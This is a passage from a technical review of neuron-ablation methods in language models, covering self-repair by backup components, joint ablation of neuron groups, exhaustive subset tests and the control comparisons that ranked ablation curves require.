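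Components often counteract each other even when nothing is ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that adjacent layers write partly opposite vectors to the residual stream in five of seven model families. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) traces this cancellation to MLP neurons that shrink what the previous layer wrote. If a later neuron normally cancels part of an earlier component's output, ablating the earlier component also removes what that neuron would have cancelled.

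Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works this way. When they changed key neurons in steps, 68 of 81 later components responded roughly in proportion. Of these, 52 opposed the key neurons' signal and 16 reinforced it. A backup that stayed inactive until the signal fell below some threshold would not have responded in proportion. This is good evidence for standing opposition in the components they tested, but they tested only components with truth-related output weights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, but it does not explain the other three.

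### Repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues measured how repair changes with model size. They used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Some attention heads retrieve that name, and later heads, called copy-suppression heads, lower its logit. They ablated enough retrieval heads in each Pythia model to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution.

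In the 410-million-parameter model, repair restored about 0.55 logits, so the margin ended slightly above where it started. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 lost logits were not recovered. One reason is that the smaller model's copy-suppression heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger model, so it had more suppression to release. The remaining attention heads also compensated less in the larger model.

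Size can't be the whole explanation, since Chinchilla 7B restored about 70% of the lost logit in its middle layers. That experiment used factual prompts and removed whole attention blocks, so the results aren't directly comparable. But they mean that a repair rate measured on one model and task may not hold for another.

### Ablating a component together with its backups

If backups hide a component's importance, ablating the component and its backups together should reveal it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using GPT-2 small and the same kind of two-name prompt. Removing the three main heads that supply the correct name lowered the average margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

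The backups already made a direct contribution of 0.57 in the intact model, which rose to 1.68 once the main heads were gone. It grew gradually as the team removed more of the main heads, which fits a proportional response better than an all-or-nothing one. To check that this growth sustained the behaviour, Gong and colleagues held the backups at their original outputs after removing the main heads. The margin fell by a further 0.57. That is about half of the 1.11 increase in the backups' contribution, so other components may have compensated in turn.

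To find backups that nobody has identified yet, the team measures each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set S. For a candidate u, the growth in its effect is

Δ(S ∪ {u}) − Δ(S) − Δ({u})

With one neuron in S, this is the pairwise interaction. With more, it combines all the interactions between u and members of S without testing every subset. The team's actual score compares the size of the change across all logits. The ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best score from a method that used only the intact model was 0.67.

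This method requires a good starting set. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the score for finding the same backups fell to about 0.40. Results were also weaker outside this well-studied circuit. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The candidates were all attention heads, so it is still unknown how well the method finds backup MLP neurons.

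Different neurons can act as backups on different prompts, which makes it hard to choose a group to ablate. A group that includes the backups for one prompt may miss those for another. Combining the backups from many prompts would produce a larger group, but many of its neurons would do nothing on any particular prompt.

Removing more heads can also change how the model compensates. In GPT-2 XL, the copy-suppression heads normally subtracted 0.41 logits, so reducing their suppression to zero can restore at most that much. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten retrieval heads, reduced suppression restored 0.32 logits, and changes in other heads and MLP blocks restored 0.51. When they removed 20 or more, those other changes restored at least twice as much as reduced suppression did. Beyond about 140 heads, normalization slightly increased the damage.

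Removing several parts of a model together doesn't always reveal importance that was hidden when each was removed alone. *Accordion* (2026) tested a language model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of three adjacent layers together had only 15–33% of the summed effect of removing each separately. For layers spaced further apart, the joint effect was 96–103% of the sum. If adjacent layers correct one another, removing just one could leave the others correcting for something that is no longer there, but the paper does not identify the mechanism.

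If ablating a group of neurons together has a large effect on a behaviour, the model can't maintain that behaviour without the group, but some of the neurons may have contributed little until the others were removed. Measuring each neuron's direct effect in the intact model helps distinguish those that were already contributing from those that mainly served as backups.

### Recovery through retraining

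Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, and the original behaviour returns as soon as the researcher stops ablating. Retraining a pruned model, one with some of its weights permanently set to zero, is a different experiment because the other weights can change to make up for the loss.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tried this on small models that they had fine-tuned to recognise names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked neurons by how differently they responded to location names and to other words, then pruned the top half. Their neurons were coordinates of each layer's output, not of an MLP block's hidden layer. The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed names and false alarms. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

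| | DistilBERT, location neurons | DistilGPT2, location neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability when neurons were removed, but regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. The neurons that responded most to location names had been most common in layer 6, the last layer, but after retraining they were most common in layer 4. Many of the neurons that came to respond to location names had previously responded to related words.

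The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. Pruning random neurons did more damage than pruning the location neurons, so the ranking did not identify the neurons most important to this model's performance. After retraining, the model also scored higher than before pruning, which suggests that its original fine-tuning had stopped too early. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore come from the extra training.

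Retraining tests whether a model can learn to do without the pruned neurons, not whether it originally relied on them. DistilBERT clearly relied on them, since its score fell to 0.034 without them, but it recovered after retraining. Models don't always recover. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed the largest 10% of individual weights from image classifiers and found that accuracy remained 10–20% below its original level even after retraining.

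## Testing every subset of a small group of neurons

Researchers can ablate every subset of a group of about a dozen neurons and measure the joint effects directly. Two studies from November 2026 did this. Shilov and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested groups of six to nine neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and Yavuz tested groups of 12 in four smaller models. One study found a group so redundant that ablating any single neuron did no damage. The other found groups in which the effect of ablating neurons together was close to the sum of their individual effects.

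### Finding groups that recur across prompts

Researchers usually pick a task, such as addition, and look for neurons that matter for it. Shilov and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They looked for neurons that repeatedly mattered together on ordinary text, and only then asked what each group did. Their method has four steps:

1. **Attribution.** They took about 10 million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and scored every neuron at the last token of each prompt. The score is an attribution-patching estimate of how much the log-probability of the model's top prediction would change, up or down, if the activation fell to zero. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
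2. **A co-occurrence graph.** They linked two neurons if both often scored highly on the same prompts. Raw counts would link the most popular neurons to almost everything, so they used a z-score, which measures how far the count exceeds what the two neurons' separate frequencies predict. A link required at least five shared prompts and a z-score of at least 8.
3. **Clustering.** The Leiden algorithm divides a graph into groups with strong internal links. A resolution setting controls their size, and higher values give smaller groups. The team pooled the groups from six settings and kept those with at most 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which scored highly on more than 20% of prompts.
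4. **Causal tests.** On about 10 million new prompts, they zeroed neurons and applied their KL thresholds for necessity and sufficiency. A group can span many layers, so they repeated the tests on different selections of its layers. A prompt counted if the group passed every test within the same selection.

Only the last step ablates neurons, and that step can't recover a neuron that the gradient scores missed. To check the scores, the team tried to recover 28 neurons in layer 18 that *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) had linked to addition. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28. For questions about weekdays, where only 15 of the 28 are relevant, the top 40 included 14 of those 15.

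### What 10.3% coverage means

At least one group passed the tests on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. Shilov and colleagues call these prompts "explained", meaning only that the group accounts for what the MLP neurons of at least one layer contribute to the prediction while attention and all the other layers run as usual. The share falls to 8.7% if a single group must account for at least four of the model's 32 layers, and to 3.3% if it must account for at least 12.

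Some groups would pass by chance, so the team built a random baseline by swapping neurons between groups while keeping each group's size and layers. In a smaller run, which used one million prompts to find the groups, the shuffled groups covered 2.9% of prompts and the real ones covered 9.9%, so the combination of neurons matters. The baseline is probably above zero because some neurons have a large effect alone, and because thousands of groups, each tested on several selections of layers, have many chances to pass.

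Most of the groups make local word choices. The team had a language model sort 5,281 of them by function, though its labels may be inaccurate or too broad. About 42% completed common phrases such as "each other", and about 20% lowered the probability of a particular word. Only 4% retrieved facts, copied from the context or did calculations. Groups that handled grammar were 3% of the total but accounted for 15% of the covered prompts, presumably because a grammatical rule applies to text on any topic.

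The other 90% of prompts may still depend on small groups that the method missed. Each run of the Leiden algorithm puts each neuron in only one group, although a neuron may take part in several computations. The results also varied with the text used to build the graph.

### The 64 subsets of the "an" group

The group that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an" has one neuron in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Shilov and colleagues first tested the whole group on 8,000 random prompts ending in the article "an". Removing the six neurons from the otherwise intact model gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. When the team instead kept the six, along with four always-on neurons, and removed the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those six layers, the median divergence was 0.053. The group was unnecessary for some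 prompts, such as "to give you an", where "example" is a familiar continuation.

Removing everything in the six layers except the always-on neurons gave a median of 3.15, lower than the 4.99 from removing the six alone. The other neurons in those layers therefore seem to distort the prediction further when the six are missing.

The team chose 100 prompts on which the group had tested as both necessary and sufficient. They removed the six neurons in all 64 combinations, with every other MLP neuron in the six layers already ablated except the four always-on neurons.

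| Group neurons kept, by layer | Number removed | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0 | 0.06 |
| Any five | 1 | 0.06–0.07 |
| 2, 8, 12, 13 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 2, 8, 13 | 3 | 2.20 |
| 5, 14 | 4 | 0.07 |
| 5, 12 | 4 | about 0.2 |
| 14 | 5 | 0.68 |
| None | 6 | 4.56 |

Keeping only the neuron in layer 14 lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, the largest effect of any single neuron. But removing it from the full group makes almost no difference, and the neurons in layers 5 and 12 can largely replace it. Which neurons remain matters more than how many, as the pair in layers 5 and 14 preserves the prediction far better than the three neurons in layers 2, 8 and 13. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting", meaning that the neurons contribute unequally to the same outcome and can partly replace one another.

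Because the surrounding layers were nearly empty, no other MLP neuron in them could compensate for a removed neuron. Any compensation must have come from within the group, or from attention and the remaining layers, which were still running. The result is good evidence of redundancy under those conditions, but the figures are not values of Δ(S) for the intact model. The 4.56 in the last row is the divergence caused by emptying the MLPs in six layers, not by removing six neurons from a working network.

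The team selected prompts on which the full group kept the divergence low and emptying the layers made it high, so the first and last rows of the table partly reflect that selection. The rows in between are more informative, but even they can't fully separate substitution from saturation, because the measure is KL divergence.

Not every group is redundant. Another group has seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 that help the model copy a name from earlier in the text. After a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the intact model repeats "Delta" with near certainty, but without the group its top prediction is "location". Removing just one of the seven neurons, in layer 23, raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Removing neurons one at a time would therefore have been enough to find this neuron, though it would have found nothing in the "an" group.

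Both groups came from the same method and passed the same tests, so passing those tests is weak evidence of how a group is organised internally. Shilov and colleagues report subset tests for four groups out of thousands, too few to estimate how common either pattern is.

### Twelve neurons that change an answer

Yavuz began with a demonstration from Goodfire, where researcher Nick Cammarata published an essay in October 2026 arguing that neurons are easier to interpret than most people think. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his estimate that about 70% of a sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons had one main meaning. It also reports an objection from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who worries that a neuron could play a different role in combination with others, even if researchers understand some of what it does.

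According to Yavuz, in one example from the essay, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but without 18 of its neurons it answered "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without those neurons and 0.91 without 18 random neurons from the same layers, which shows that the 18 neurons mattered as a group. Yavuz wanted to know how many of them the effect required, and whether other neurons could have produced it. Qwen3-32B was too large for his hardware, so he studied the same kind of effect in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B.

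Yavuz wrote 20 questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model must first identify Simba, which Yavuz calls the bridge, and then recall that Scar killed Simba's father. The models could recall almost all the individual facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 questions correctly, and often gave the bridge as the answer. He kept the questions that a model answered correctly with a logit for the correct answer at least 1 higher than the logit for the bridge.

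Yavuz mainly patched neurons instead of removing them. He ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and recorded the activations at the last token. He then chose 12 neurons separately for each question and model, and copied their recorded activations into runs on the full question, testing all 4,096 subsets. The answer flips if the logit of the bridge (the answer to the first step) rises above the correct answer's.

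| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer: median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no shared neurons each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The random neurons came from the same layers and received the same kind of patch, but Yavuz drew only one random group per question. The flips also appeared in generated text. When Yavuz patched the selected neurons, the model began its answer with the bridge on 9, 9 and 8 questions respectively.

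Patching raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the correct answer's logit by a median of 3.7. When Yavuz copied activations from a different two-step question, unrelated to the right bridge, the margin still typically fell by 85–92%. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the correct answer, and Yavuz does not claim that the neurons represent only the bridge.

### Why the sufficient group is often not unique

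Flipping an answer rarely required all 12 neurons. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped it had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. On many other questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. Finding a group that changes an answer therefore doesn't show that it is the only group that could.

Here, a subset is "sufficient" if patching it is enough to change the answer. This differs from the property Shilov and colleagues tested, which is whether a group is enough to preserve an answer when other neurons are removed.

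Whether separate subsets exist also depends on how confident the model was initially. Yavuz pooled the 28 cases in which the full group flipped the answer. He found separate subsets in 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin was below 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it was 4 or more.

Two separate groups of neurons can each flip the answer even without any redundancy. Suppose patching each of six neurons lowers the margin by 1 and the effects add exactly. If the margin starts at 2, patching any three neurons flips the answer, so the six can be split into two groups that each suffice. If the margin starts at 5, the answer flips only when all six are patched. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, and only the starting margin differs.

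Yavuz acknowledges that the link with confidence is exploratory. He chose the cutoff of 4 after inspecting the results for Qwen, and the questions with large margins may differ from the others in other ways. When he stopped counting exact ties as flips, the number of Qwen questions with separate subsets fell from four to three. He also identified these subsets from logits alone, without checking that ablating each one changed the generated answer.

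### How nearly the effects added up

For each group of 12 neurons, Yavuz compared the measured effect of every subset with the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Multiplied by a constant, these sums typically explained 84–90% of the variation between subsets, depending on the model. The constant (the slope) would be 1 if the effects added exactly. It was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.80 for Llama and 0.83 for Gemma, so an average subset had about four-fifths of the effect predicted by adding its neurons' individual effects.

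Only 22 of the 2,112 individual pairs across the three models showed a clear interaction. But Yavuz used low-precision arithmetic, which produced errors of up to 0.5 logits. He counted an interaction only if it was at least three times the error measured for that model, so he could have missed interactions of almost 1.5 logits in the model with the largest error.

Much smaller interactions would be enough to explain the slopes. Suppose patching any one of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1, but patching all 12 together lowers it by only 9.6. Spread evenly over the 66 pairs, the difference of 2.4 is an interaction of about −0.04 per pair. A group's effect can therefore differ by a fifth from the sum of its neurons' separate effects, even if no pair has a large interaction.

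The effects carried over well to other wordings of the same question. Yavuz ranked the 4,095 non-empty subsets by their effect on the original wording and again by their effect on a new one, and the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.98. This is weaker evidence than 4,095 independent measurements would give, because when a subset's effect is close to the sum of its neurons' individual effects, the ranking of all the subsets depends mostly on 12 single-neuron effects.

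The groups were fairly specific to the questions used to choose them. Patching the same neurons on a new question, with activations from that question's own first step, typically lowered the margin by 9–18% of its original size, compared with 152–189% on the question used to choose the neurons. However, in a separate experiment on a fourth model, Qwen3-0.6B, Yavuz found a group that transferred to new questions and showed no sign of carrying content specific to them.

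### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Removing any one neuron from the "an" group had almost no effect, so the single effects added up to far less than the joint effect of removing them all. In Yavuz's groups, the single effects added up to somewhat more than the joint effect. Several differences between the experiments could produce this contrast even if the neurons in both were organised similarly.

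One difference between the studies is how they measured the effect of ablation. Shilov and colleagues used KL divergence, which barely changes while a model stays confident, and Yavuz used the logit margin.

Redundancy also affects removal and patching in opposite ways. When two neurons are redundant, the effects of removing each one alone add up to less than the effect of removing both. If patching either of two neurons is enough to make the model switch to the bridge, each patch has the full effect alone and the second adds nothing, so the single effects add up to more than the effect of patching both. A slope below 1 is therefore compatible with redundancy among the patched neurons. It could also mean that the neurons depend on one another, or that later layers compensate more as the disruption grows. Yavuz's measurements do not separate these explanations.

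The way the neurons were chosen also contributes to the difference in results. Yavuz selected half of each group for having strong effects when patched individually, so that half excluded any neuron that did nothing when patched alone. Shilov and colleagues grouped neurons that scored highly on the same prompts, and ran the subset tests on prompts where the whole group mattered. A neuron could belong to such a group even if removing it alone did no damage.

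Finally, Shilov and colleagues nearly emptied the surrounding layers, while Yavuz left the rest of the model intact. Comparing the studies directly would require testing the same group both ways with the same measure. For the "an" group, the missing test would be to remove each of the 64 subsets in turn from the otherwise intact model and record the margin between words that begin with a vowel and words that don't.

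Both studies intervene only at the last token, so they miss neurons that act earlier in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues tested a single model. Yavuz describes his results as pilot-scale, with at most 11 questions per model and no model above 1.7 billion parameters.

### Larger groups with a division of labour

The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B have about 268 million subsets. Testing them all on a single prompt would take about three days at 1,000 subsets a second. The team instead tested the whole group, all the other neurons in the same layer, and one pair from the group.

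They selected the neurons by what they write to the residual stream rather than by their individual effects. They first used a trained search to find a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries the sum. Swapping the values along those directions between two prompts changed the model's answer as expected from the sums. They then chose the neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors had more than 40% of their length along those directions, a cutoff they set by eye.

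The same neurons were important for questions about dates and times. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converts 14 to February. The table shows accuracy in percent, with cyclic questions limited to one full cycle.

| Task | Intact | 28 neurons removed | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |
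| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |

The 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, account for most of the layer's contribution to accuracy on these tasks. But accuracy stays well above guessing without them, so other parts of the model must also contribute. The result also depends on wording. When a question asked for the time of a flight in a given number of hours, the 28 neurons were not enough to preserve the layer's contribution. Accuracy was 39.5% in the intact model, 23.0% with the 28 neurons removed and 20.3% with the rest of the layer removed.

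The neurons form clusters whose activations repeat as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A cluster with period 10 responds the same way to sums of 4, 14 and 24, so it helps determine the last digit. Two neurons with period 2 separate odd sums from even ones. When Feucht and colleagues removed only this pair, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

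This differs from the redundancy in the "an" group because each cluster supplies something the others don't. The neurons within a cluster also work together. The outputs of the six neurons with period 5 add up to a vector whose angle roughly indicates the sum's remainder after division by 5. From overall accuracy alone, we could tell that removing some of these neurons does damage, but not that different neurons prevent different errors.

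For still larger groups, researchers can at least check whether important neurons remain outside the group. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, using short phrases such as "The parents", which should lead to "are" and not "is". They ranked neurons by a gradient-based score, counting the same neuron separately at each position in the text, and kept the top of the ranking. They then used two tests, both with mean ablation:

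- **Faithfulness** is the share of the logit margin that survives when only the selected neurons keep their own activations. A perfect score is 1.
- **Completeness** is the share that survives when the selected neurons are the ones ablated. A perfect score is 0, despite the name.

Both scores use the margin with every neuron ablated as the zero point. With about 200 neurons, both were nearly perfect on held-out phrases. The high completeness score is evidence that no full set of substitutes remained outside the group, since such a set would have sustained the margin after the group was ablated. The scores don't show how many of the neurons in the group are necessary, or whether some of them are substitutes for one another.

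Arora and colleagues also asked the instruction-tuned version of the model a two-step question: what is the capital of the state containing Dallas? They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, in six clusters. They multiplied each cluster's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, which changed the model's top answer for five of the clusters. For instance, suppressing the two "Texas" neurons produced the capitals of other states. Scaling the six neurons in the "state" cluster did not change the top answer.

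One neuron in layer 23 had a large influence on its own. On 50 questions about state capitals, the team multiplied its activation by factors between 0 and 2, and for most questions they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The larger factors used on the clusters are harder to interpret as ablations, because multiplying an activation by −4 reverses and amplifies the neuron's contribution instead of removing it.

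## Removing large ranked groups, and the controls this needs

Researchers can test every subset of about a dozen neurons, but many studies remove hundreds or thousands. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, 1% of the MLP neurons is about 4,600. With groups this large, researchers score every neuron, rank the neurons by score and ablate the top k together. Repeating this with larger values of k gives an ablation curve, which plots performance against the number of neurons removed. A second curve plots performance when the same number of neurons are removed at random.

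If performance falls faster along the ranked curve, the highly ranked neurons matter more than average. But separate controls are needed to check whether the damage comes from only one or two of them, and whether it affects everything the model does rather than just the behaviour being studied.

### Ablation curves before large language models

*On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) used ablation curves to compare image classifiers. The researchers trained some networks on correct labels and others on shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising each image. They then removed units in ten random orders, setting each to zero because setting it to its average did more damage. The networks that had memorised their labels lost accuracy sooner. Across 192 networks trained on correct labels with various settings, the area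 under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.91 with accuracy on new images.

The team also trained digit classifiers with dropout. They reasoned that this could lead a network to copy information to other units, but only as many times as it needed to withstand the dropout rate, the share of units that dropout switches off at a time. The networks did hold up until the share of ablated units reached that rate. Beyond it, networks that had memorised shuffled labels deteriorated much faster than the others. A flat start to an ablation curve can therefore mean that other units held the same information as the removed ones, even if each removed unit was doing something useful.

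Morcos and colleagues also tested whether selective units are important. If μ₁ is a unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ₂ its average on all the other classes, its selectivity is

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. In the digit network, selectivity hardly predicted how much damage removing a unit did, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, and the early layers accounted for most of this negative relationship.

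These correlations come from removing one unit at a time, so other units could have compensated for the loss of some selective units and hidden their importance. The team also measured the loss over all classes, although a unit that responds to one class may matter mainly for that class. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) cites later work on image networks that found such class-specific contributions.

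Dalvi and colleagues applied ranked ablation to translation and language models built from LSTMs, a recurrent design that transformers have largely replaced. Each neuron was one coordinate of the hidden state, and each translation model had about 2,000. They trained three models on separate thirds of the data and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model, assuming that independently trained models develop similar neurons for important information. Removing the 50 highest-scoring neurons lowered translation quality by 15–20 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations, while removing the 50 lowest-scoring neurons lowered it by 0.5.

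The large difference shows that the ranking was informative. But any useful score will put idle neurons at the bottom, so a comparison with random neurons is a stricter test.

### How the score changes the group

Different scores can select almost entirely different neurons. When Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by how much their activations varied, or by their distance from the mean, fewer than 10% of the top 50 matched the top 50 from the cross-model ranking. Removing the top neurons from these two rankings also did less damage than removing those from the cross-model ranking.

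Recent studies of language models mostly use one of four kinds of score:

| Score | Ranks a neuron highly if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Activation size | its activation is large on average | ignores what the neuron writes and whether later layers use it |
| Selectivity | its activation differs between two kinds of text | the texts may differ in more ways than intended |
| Gradient attribution | a small change in its activation would change the output, scaled by the size of the ablation | misses neurons whose backups hide their effect |
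| Sensitivity to noise | its activation changes greatly when noise disturbs the input | a sensitive neuron need not affect the output |

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) compares three ways of choosing 28 neurons in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 28 layers. The first two score each neuron by the size of u · x, one of the two factors in its activation. The first takes the neurons with the highest average scores. The second takes those whose scores differ most between random inputs and questions from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text. The third takes one random neuron from each layer.

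The intact model averaged 60.6% on six benchmarks. It scored 60.3% without the neurons with high averages, 60.5% without the random ones and 42.8% without the selective ones. In this test, only ranking by selectivity found neurons that mattered much to the model's scores.

Ranking neurons by activation size did work for a larger group. When the researchers used this ranking to choose 20 neurons in every layer, 560 in total, removing them lowered the average to 37.1%. Removing 20 random neurons per layer left it at 60.4%. One possible reason the smaller group had less effect is that activations are larger in some layers than in others, so the 28 neurons with the highest average activations may all have come from a few layers.

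In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used selectivity to choose much larger groups. They borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain, showing each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. They then ranked units by how much more strongly each one responded to the sentences than to the non-words. These units are coordinates of the residual stream after each layer, not MLP neurons, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 131,072 of them.

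The team removed between 0.125% and 1% of the units in ten models and tested the models on grammar and general language understanding. Removing just the top 0.125%, about 164 units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, caused a large drop of 0.8 standard deviations, while removing the same number of random units caused a drop of 0.1. Without its top 1% of units, Llama continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of". With a random 1% removed, it still continued with "jumps over the lazy dog".

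Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, ranked MLP neurons by average activation on medical articles. They tested base, instruction-tuned and medical versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Zeroing the top 1% lowered scores on medical tests by 20% on average, and zeroing the top 5% lowered them by 62.6%. They concluded that a small set of neurons carries important medical information. But they describe no comparison with random neurons for this experiment, so the results don't show that zeroing the top-ranked neurons lowers scores more than zeroing the same number of random ones.

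### Whether one neuron does all the damage

Suppose removing ten neurons together lowers the logit margin by 10. Three further tests help show how the neurons share that effect: removing each neuron alone, removing all but one, and removing random sets of five. The table gives the drop in margin for five possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | One removed alone | Nine removed, one spared | Random five removed |
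|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron does everything | 10 for that neuron, 0 for the others | 0 if that neuron is spared, otherwise 10 | 10 in half of draws, otherwise 0 |
| Two neurons back each other up, eight do nothing | 0 | 0 if either of the two is spared, otherwise 10 | 10 in 2 of 9 draws, otherwise 0 |
| All ten contribute equally | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Any one of the ten is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten are needed | 10 | 10 | 10 |

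Sparing one neuron at a time while removing the rest of the group can distinguish a redundant pair among eight idle neurons from ten neurons that all back one another up, which removing each neuron by itself can't do. For a group of several thousand, a researcher can save time by sparing blocks of 100 neurons and then testing the neurons within any block that matters.

Running the ablation curve in reverse order takes even less compute. Suppose performance collapses when the seventh of ten neurons is removed. If that neuron is solely responsible, the collapse will come at the fourth step in the reversed order, when that neuron is removed. If removing any seven neurons would cause a collapse, it will still come at the seventh step.

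These tests matter most for claims about very small groups. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* that removing a handful of neurons can disable a language model. They added random noise to the model's input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed neurons, starting from the top of the list, until perplexity rose at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 18 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 18 tokens.

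Ablating between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to make each of 21 models collapse. Qin and colleagues say in their abstract that perplexity rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude in a 72-billion-parameter model, but according to their results table, that rise occurred in Gemma-7B. Perplexity in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 10 to about 22,400, which is still a complete collapse.

For two small models, the team removed every subset of the four neurons that caused the collapse.

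| Neurons removed | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

This is strong evidence of a joint effect. Sparing any one of the four prevents the collapse, so no single neuron or pair is responsible. The result also holds if we measure damage by average log-probability, from which perplexity is computed. In the smaller model, the four single effects add up to about 0.09, while the joint effect is 11.4. Saturation is an unlikely explanation, because a model with a perplexity of 18 already predicts many tokens with low confidence, and any large damage from removing one neuron would have shown up on those tokens.

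The finding may not apply to the other 19 models. Qin and colleagues always remove neurons in ranked order, so a group can include neurons that contribute nothing. For example, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model collapsed after they removed 45 neurons, but the collapse could depend on all 45, on two of them or only on the last. A reversed curve would help to narrow down which neurons matter.

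These neurons also seem to differ from the MLP neurons described earlier. Most are in what Qin and colleagues call the down-projection, the step that turns the hidden layer into the block's output, so they are probably coordinates of that output. The team reports about 226 million neurons in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, almost 500 times the number in its MLP hidden layers.

The team separately tested the gate and up projections, which feed the hidden layer. Removing the top 10 neurons there raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct from 18 to 40. Removing the top 100 left it at 40, and removing the top 1,000 raised it only to 43. Almost all the damage therefore came from the first ten neurons, and possibly from just one of them. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, perplexity stayed below 17 with up to 100 neurons removed, but had reached 498 by the time 1,000 were removed.

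*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* leaves the same question open for its 28 selective neurons. The paper reports that removing a single neuron usually barely changes the loss, but the 28 could still include an exception. Removing all 28 caused a 17.8-point drop, about three-quarters of the drop from removing the group of 560, so it would be worth repeating the test with a different one of the 28 left intact each time.

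### Random groups that make a fair comparison

The minimum control is to remove a random group of the same size, but this can be too weak a comparison. Many neurons are nearly inactive on any given text, and removing them changes very little. Removing almost any group of active neurons would do more damage, even if those neurons contribute nothing to the behaviour under study. The layer the neurons come from also matters. Morcos and colleagues found in all three of their image networks that removing units from early layers did more damage than removing units from later ones.

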